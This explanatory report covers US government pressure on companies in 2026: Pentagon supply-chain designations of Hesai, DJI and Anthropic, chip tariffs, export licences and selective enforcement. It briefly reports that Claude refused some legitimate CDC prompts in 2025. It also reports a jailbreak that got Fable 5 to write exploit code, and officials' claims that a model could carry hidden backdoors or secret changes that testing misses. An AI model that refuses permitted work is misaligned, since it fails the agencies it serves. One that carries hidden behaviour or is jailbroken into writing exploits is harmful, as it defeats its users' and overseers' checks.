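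A related power, section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021, covers many more companies. It requires the secretary of defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon may not contract with listed companies, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy must withhold various contracts, grants and loans from them. The list grew considerably in June 2026 and includes businesses in AI, semiconductors and shipping, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). Like section 3252, the law does not require the Pentagon to give a company a chance to respond before listing it.

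In January 2024 the Pentagon listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. After the company sued, officials withdrew the listing that October and immediately issued a new one on additional grounds, without showing Hesai the evidence first. On 18 August 2026 the appeals court in Washington held that the Constitution required them to show Hesai the evidence before relisting it.

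Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the "stigma-plus" test, under which the government owes a company due process when it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right. The test goes back to a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices forbidding liquor stores to sell to a woman in his town. For Hesai, the label was the stigma and the automatic loss of eligibility for contracts was the "plus". The company did not have to name a contract it hoped to win, because the government had taken away its right to be considered.

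The Pentagon therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the decision became final. Government lawyers objected that a warning might help companies hide their ties to Beijing. Garcia accepted that officials can sometimes delay notice, as when they seize a yacht that its owner could sail away, but they must give specific reasons. Hesai already knew that it was under suspicion, so the government could not explain what further notice would have revealed. Hesai also did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the outcome.

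How a company frames its claim can decide the case. Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a due process claim by the Chinese drone maker DJI. Garcia (2026) explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that DJI had argued only that the listing largely shut it out of its trade, which failed because DJI still led the world market. DJI had not properly argued that losing eligibility for contracts was enough. The court also accepted a news article about Chinese subsidies as sufficient evidence for one of the Pentagon's findings. Because the bar for evidence is so low, a chance to answer the accusation before officials decide may help a company more than a lawsuit afterwards.

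The reasoning in Hesai's case seems to apply to section 3252 too, at least when the Pentagon announces a designation publicly, since the supplier then suffers both the stigma and the loss of eligibility. Under the same reasoning, the government would have to justify any use of section 4713's urgent procedure with specific facts. But the ruling gave Hesai little immediate relief, because the court sent the case back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing, and the department had already named the company again in June.

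## What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026?

Unlike Hesai, Anthropic was an American supplier that the Pentagon had cleared for top-secret work. The formal designation came only seven days after the first threat to designate it. The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. Neither side disputed most of the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it.

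### A cleared supplier

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA gave Claude the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work. A month later the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. In August, Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, to all three branches of the federal government.

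Anthropic says its government customers only ever praised Claude's performance. Government lawyers later pointed to one problem from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

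In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, roughly, weapons that kill without a human making the decision.

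The usage policy for Pentagon work had always contained these two bans, though it already permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The bans were in force when officials granted the clearance and signed the $200 million agreement.

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. In a 15 January email, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor if Anthropic did not suit its needs.

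The public argument was less polite. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January included a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and in February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject. News reports described the negotiations through unnamed sources and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise".

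### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering.

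At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

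The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too risky for military systems and the other that it is too valuable to lose. They make more sense if Hegseth wanted to avoid depending on a supplier with a veto, since he could do that either by dropping Anthropic or by overriding its veto. He could have wanted either outcome without believing that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

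Amodei rejected the terms in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values, or could not yet do the work safely and reliably.

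President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that had tried to "strong-arm" the department, and he ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that period.

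A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the transition. Hegseth called the decision final, but the memo justifying it was not written until three days later.

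### Agencies follow the president's order

Civilian agencies with no part in the dispute began dropping Claude that evening. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

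Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Some agencies took only temporary steps. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, suspended access "until further guidance".

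### Two designations and an unfinished deal

Michael finished his memo on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day under both supply-chain statutes, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March, without the Pentagon's reasoning. Anthropic saw the papers behind the section 3252 designation only after it sued on 9 March, and according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it received the section 4713 determination on 19 March.

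The section 3252 designation legally covered only purchases for national security systems, but on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts.

Negotiations continued, however. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he had gone over Anthropic's latest draft with his lawyers and thought "we are very close here". He attached new contract language and hoped it would work, as he was running out of time. In his memo two days earlier, he had called the company a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat. Judge Lin found the email and the memo difficult to reconcile. Officials may have meant the designation partly as leverage for a deal, or Michael may have been trying to settle a dispute that had moved beyond his control.

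The emails in evidence end on 4 March. The same day, the news site The Information published what it described as an internal memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties. It quoted him as calling the safety measures in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater" and much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging "straight up lies". It is unclear whether the leak ended the talks.

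### The Pentagon's reasons

In his four-page memo, Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable" contract negotiation had turned in stages into a threat. The main concern was the veto Hegseth had raised in February. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made the same point in April, writing that military authority rests with the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about how the military would use Claude than about who should make the final decision.

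Michael also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. On that reading, Anthropic was offering some flexibility on its bans, but a commander who needed an exception during an attack would still have had to wait for the company's answer.

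Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the company's terms clearly permitted that use. In his declaration of 17 March, he traced the complaint to a remark an unnamed executive made to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. The evidence does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection. An officer who heard the remark secondhand might still have wondered whether Anthropic would object next time.

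The technical claims were weaker. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also said the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to update it. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

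Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral judgments, whatever the contract said. Testing might miss such a change if the testers never triggered it. But any developer could do this, so the argument depends on a particular reason to distrust Anthropic. As that reason, Michael's memo cited the company's conduct in the negotiations, including its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The lawyers said the department would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and would not have kept negotiating if its real complaint had been about speech. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures.

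### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave practical reasons for both limits. It had pointed out a gap in surveillance law to the Pentagon, and it also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. Better models could weaken the argument about weapons, but they would not close the gap in the law.

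Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that removing limits it considered essential would defeat the purpose for which its founders had created the company. Its lawyers told the appeals court in Washington that the department "may choose its contractors", but they objected to officials using a law against sabotage on a company that had disagreed with them. In the leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the government disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines.

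The appeals court described the cause of the designation differently from Judge Lin. In its 8 April order, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. It did not mention the company's public statements in that summary.

### What the measures cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Lin accepted as undisputed that defense contractors had begun reassessing their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it. More than 100 business customers made inquiries, which shows that they were worried but not how many left.

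Anthropic forecast that it would lose at least half of its Pentagon-related revenue if every measure stayed in force and it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. But on 26 March Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. The appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation, and described the danger to Anthropic as "relatively contained" financial harm to one company. Because that designation remained in force, contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

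Other companies had costs too. Trade associations for government contractors, which supported Anthropic in the case, told the district court that some members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some would have to rebuild products containing Anthropic-assisted work to keep their Pentagon contracts. They gave no totals. In addition, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures would discourage experts from publicly debating the technology's risks.

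### Mythos and a partial thaw

Within weeks of the designations, parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". News outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, were already deploying it.

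Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable security risk. Officials may have wanted Mythos to defend networks, where Anthropic's two bans hardly matter, and distrusted the company only on weapons and surveillance, but that would have been a reason for a narrower exclusion.

Relations worsened again in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. The order followed a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the episode to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose cloud business owns at least 10% of Anthropic.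 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order in late June, but he allowed only trusted cyber defenders to use Mythos 5 and kept Fable 5 restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The White House had cleared both models by 1 July, after a security review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

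By September, officials were contradicting each other in public. Asked on 2 September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said yes, because the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". The next day, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, both at the Department of War and for the defense industry. Curi (2026) also reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that personality differences had contributed to the earlier conflict, and that Anthropic had given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House.

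### The position in December 2026

Michael could say this because Judge Lin's final ruling a week earlier had struck down only the section 3252 designation. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, which Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

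The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the rehearing request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude at a discount under the agreement that GSA expanded in October.

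## How do tariff exemptions, export licences and ownership stakes give officials leverage?

Tariffs and export controls can hurt companies that sell the government nothing, whereas a supply-chain designation mainly hurts those that sell to the government or its contractors. Officials announce a burden on a whole industry, such as a 25% tariff on chips, and then grant relief to particular firms. A firm whose rivals already have relief loses money until it gets relief too, so it has a reason to please the officials who grant relief, even in matters unrelated to trade.

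Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied requests for exemption from the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods from 2018. Firms that had donated to Republicans were more likely to win exemptions, and firms that had donated to Democrats were less likely. The pattern gives executives a reason to think their politics matter, though it does not show that anyone demanded donations.

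Officials have more leverage when they keep more discretion. A firm has to stay on good terms with a cabinet secretary if its relief depends on the secretary's opinion rather than on a published test.

### Chips for data centres

President Trump's 25% tariff on certain advanced chips took effect on 15 January 2026. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for US data centres, research, startups and several other uses. The commerce secretary may exempt any other use that he decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain, weighing whatever factors he thinks relevant.

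Frontier developers depend on the data-centre exemption. They train and run their models on large numbers of imported chips, often rented from cloud companies, which would pass on much of any tariff. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 almost free of the tariff. A 25% tariff on all of them would have been about $36 billion, though the tariff covers only some types of chip. Without the exemption, a developer whose new data centre needed $10 billion of covered chips would pay an extra $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the ceiling of Anthropic's cancelled Pentagon agreement.

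The exemption is provisional. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that the department had not published the report by late August. CCIA, whose members include companies that would pay the tariff, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year.

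The tariff exemption for chips gives officials an opportunity for pressure, but there is no public evidence that they have used it to demand that a frontier developer change its safety commitments. The exemption depends on how a buyer uses the chips, so ending it to punish Anthropic would also hurt OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Officials could target a single firm more easily by questioning its paperwork, since the proclamation lets the secretary require importers to certify how they will use the chips.

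A planned second phase would give officials more to bargain with. The proclamation outlined a broader chip tariff at a "significant" rate, with discounts for companies that invest in American production. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick was still working on the tariff in September 2026, when he said that firms producing in the United States would pay no duty and others should expect to pay. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described the exemption as covering companies that *commit* to manufacture in the country. If a commitment is sufficient, officials have to judge whether it is large enough and whether the company has kept it, so they keep their leverage after granting the exemption.

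### Apple's exemption

A company can win relief from a tariff before the tariff exists, as Apple did in 2025. In May, Trump threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made abroad. On 6 August, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, joined him in the Oval Office and promised another $100 billion of investment in the United States, raising the company's total pledge to $600 billion over four years. Cook also gave Trump a glass plaque on a gold base. That day Trump announced a 100% tariff on imported chips and said that companies building in the United States, such as Apple, would not pay it.

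The January tariff was much narrower than this and exempted chips for consumer products. As of September, Apple's special treatment was therefore largely a promise about a tariff the administration was still designing. Apple would struggle to enforce such a promise in court, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Trump publicly sought investment from Apple, not a change in how it builds or releases AI.

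### Paying for permission to export

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume sales. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published any rule requiring it. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few.

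In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. This time officials collected the money through the new chip tariff. Chips made in Taiwan went to the United States for testing, became liable for the tariff on arrival, and then continued to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation ruled this out, so in practice the import tariff worked much like a charge on exports.

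It raised little money at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. China let the first chips in for ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

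Nvidia stopped selling H200 chips to China on 17 November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt a day after the government issued new export rules and a week after Jensen Huang, who had arranged the sales with Trump, stepped down. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company still had permission to sell when it stopped. The licence was a weak basis for the business because it depended on Huang's relationship with Trump.

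### The Intel stake

On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan visited the White House a few days later, and on 22 August the government agreed to take almost 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. The money came from federal awards that Intel had already won but not yet received. Intel could reasonably have expected that money without giving up any shares, which makes it harder to tell whether it accepted an offer or gave in to a threat. Intel also benefited from the deal, which removed profit-sharing and repayment terms from an earlier grant.

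The formal terms of the government's stake in Intel limit its influence. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with some exceptions. It can buy another 5% only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-making business. But a shareholder that also sets tariffs has other ways to help its investment. Officials could favour requests for tariff relief from companies that buy Intel's chips, and a developer planning a data centre might choose those chips in the hope of getting relief. The published terms contain no such condition and do not cover AI models.

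### What the law allows

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services they used. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars officials from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. Taking a 15% share of revenue in return for a licence appears to violate both the Constitution and the Act. The government could argue that the companies paid voluntarily, but this is hard to believe if they could not get licences otherwise.

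The law is clearer than the chances of enforcing it. Nvidia and AMD wanted the licences and had little reason to sue, and outsiders would have trouble showing that the payments injured them. The H200 arrangement is also easier to defend, because officials charge the duty when the chips enter the country. A challenger would have to persuade a court to look past the duty's form as an import charge and consider its effect, which is to tax chips that leave the country while exempting most that stay.

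On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ended the president's most flexible means of imposing tariffs. It ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize them. Trump had used the act to set and change tariffs on nearly every country, often within days. The act lets a president "regulate" imports and exports during an emergency, but Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that if "regulate" included taxing, the act would also authorize taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

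Several narrower powers remain:

| Power | What officials must find first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 232 (1962) | Imports threaten national security | No cap on the rate or duration |
| Section 301 (1974) | A foreign government's practices unfairly burden American commerce | Aimed at that country's trade; lapses after four years unless renewed |
| Section 201 (1974) | A surge in imports has seriously injured an American industry | 50 percentage points, for up to eight years |
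| Section 122 (1974) | A serious balance-of-payments problem | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 338 (1930) | A country discriminates against American commerce | 50% |

Section 232 matters most to AI developers because Trump used it for the chip tariff, which the ruling left in place. It requires an investigation first, but then gives the president wide freedom to choose the rate and the exemptions. In July 2026 he used it to offer lower tariffs to aluminium companies that expand American smelting (Chen 2026, *Trump offers tariff relief to aluminum producers investing in US smelters*). In October he acted on imports of robots (White House 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*). Officials also use Section 301 heavily. In November USTR (2026), the president's trade office, found that manufacturing practices in 14 economies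 justified action. The ruling thus slowed officials more than it reduced their power to impose tariffs.

### The case for bargaining firm by firm

Defenders of these deals argue mainly that they serve industrial policy. According to the January proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs, so a disruption abroad could weaken its armed forces. A tariff alone would raise costs for every company that uses chips, including AI developers, years before new factories opened. Exemptions spare the companies the government wants to grow and reward those that build at home. Defenders of the Intel deal add that taxpayers should share in the profits if they pay for the factories.

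This defence works well when the condition serves the purpose of the tariff and any firm can meet it. For example, a published formula that gave every chip maker the same discount per dollar invested would leave officials little room for favouritism. The defence works less well for the China payments. If selling H200 chips to China endangers national security, a 25% charge does not remove the danger, and if the sales are safe, the security case for requiring a licence is weak. Huang's argument that conceding the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry was better, but it only supports permitting the sales and does not justify charging for them.

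### Export controls on AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did this by sending an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect without a published rule or a chance to comment.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. The department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to control such access. One rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. An Anthropic customer,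 Legion LegalTech, sued, but such suits are difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The government lifted the controls within weeks.

Before issuing an order, officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, an official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a security threat, but was given no details. The letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix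 anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The two sides disagree about Anthropic's response, but both describe a demand followed by a penalty. The government was reacting to a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could do the same. Some caution was reasonable, because officials had to decide quickly about a model closely related to one that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. But a ban on foreign users was poorly suited to a flaw that Americans could exploit too.

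The episode is also the clearest case of a developer getting relief after changing its policies. Before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised to:

- give officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks
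- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help to write a voluntary security standard for the industry

Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove noted that Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which an open fight with the administration could obstruct.

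The timing suggests an exchange, at least for the filter, although no published document makes these promises a condition of relief and Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The changes tightened Anthropic's safeguards and gave officials more say before a release, but left the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in place. The Pentagon kept its designation in force. Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

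Foreign customers had no part in the bargaining. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They advise governments to secure guarantees of access and models that they can run on their own computers. If customers follow this advice, a two-week order could cost American developers sales long after it ends. Officials can also offer developers help abroad. Companies chosen for the administration's AI exports program get faster licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). This gives officials another opportunity for pressure, but there is no evidence that they have asked a developer to change its safety policies in return for a place in the program.

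While Anthropic's Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 companies got access at first, and OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). DW reported that OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

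The limits had ended by 8 July. In *Scoop* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the government had given no permission because none was necessary. The official cited Trump's order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and said that companies alone decide when to release them. OpenAI was therefore legally free to refuse the request, and nobody has reported that officials threatened it. But the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI's executives knew this when they received the request.

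## How does selective enforcement work, and why is it hard to prove?

Officials can also pressure a company by enforcing the law selectively. They can hurt a critic by pursuing conduct that usually goes unpunished, or help a friend by overlooking a violation. The law itself is valid, and the target often did break it, so a court has to look for the fault in the official's reasons.

### Broad laws and few enforcers

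The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Most large companies have made some claim, in an advertisement or a privacy policy, that an investigator could call misleading, as has any developer that advertises its model as safe. The FTC has little more than a thousand employees to police most of the American economy, so it has to ignore most possible violations. It usually chooses cases for good reasons, such as the seriousness of the harm or the strength of the evidence. But the same discretion lets an official pick a target first and then look for an offence. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson told federal prosecutors that this was the greatest danger of abuse in their work.

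Officials need little evidence to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or to make sure that a company is obeying the law. The FTC can then send a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and can require documents and testimony. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The recipient normally can't contest the demand in court until then, and an agency that never asks can leave the matter open indefinitely.

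The recipient of an investigative demand has to search its records, pay lawyers and prepare its executives to testify. A company that is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in 2026, may also have to warn investors. A demand can harm the recipient in less obvious ways, too. In 2025 the FTC sent one to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), some of the group's partners then stopped communicating with it, it had trouble keeping staff, and it dropped a story about conditions that the FTC had placed on a merger. The FTC had not accused the group of anything in court.

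### What a defendant has to prove

A criminal defendant can argue that prosecutors singled them out in violation of the constitutional right to equal protection. The argument goes back to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, and officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants while approving all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants. The Supreme Court freed a launderer whom the city had jailed for working without a permit. Few later defendants have had statistical evidence this strong.

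*Wayte v. United States* (1985) set the modern test. The defendant must show a discriminatory effect, meaning that prosecutors spared others in a similar position who did not share the defendant's race, religion or protected opinions. The defendant must also show a discriminatory purpose, meaning that officials chose to prosecute at least partly *because of* that characteristic. David Wayte had refused to register for the military draft and had told officials so in writing. Hundreds of thousands of other young men had not registered either, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. Officials knew that this policy would fall mainly on protesters. The Court held that this knowledge was not enough, because the policy treated all reported non-registrants the same way.

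By the same reasoning, an agency could probably investigate only AI developers that disclose their own safety incidents, even though this would burden the most candid companies most.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) dealt with how a defendant can get the evidence it needs. Several Black men charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles asked for documents on how prosecutors chose their cases. They pointed out that the defendants in all 24 such cases that the public defender's office closed in 1991 were Black. The Court refused, 8–1, because the men had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged with the same crimes and did not. A defendant therefore has to go through these steps:

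1. Identify others who committed the same offence in similar circumstances, and whom prosecutors could have charged but did not.
2. Offer some evidence that an improper purpose explains the difference.
3. If the judge finds both showings credible, obtain the prosecutors' documents.
4. Use them to prove both effect and purpose by clear evidence, which is what it takes to overcome the presumption that prosecutors acted properly.

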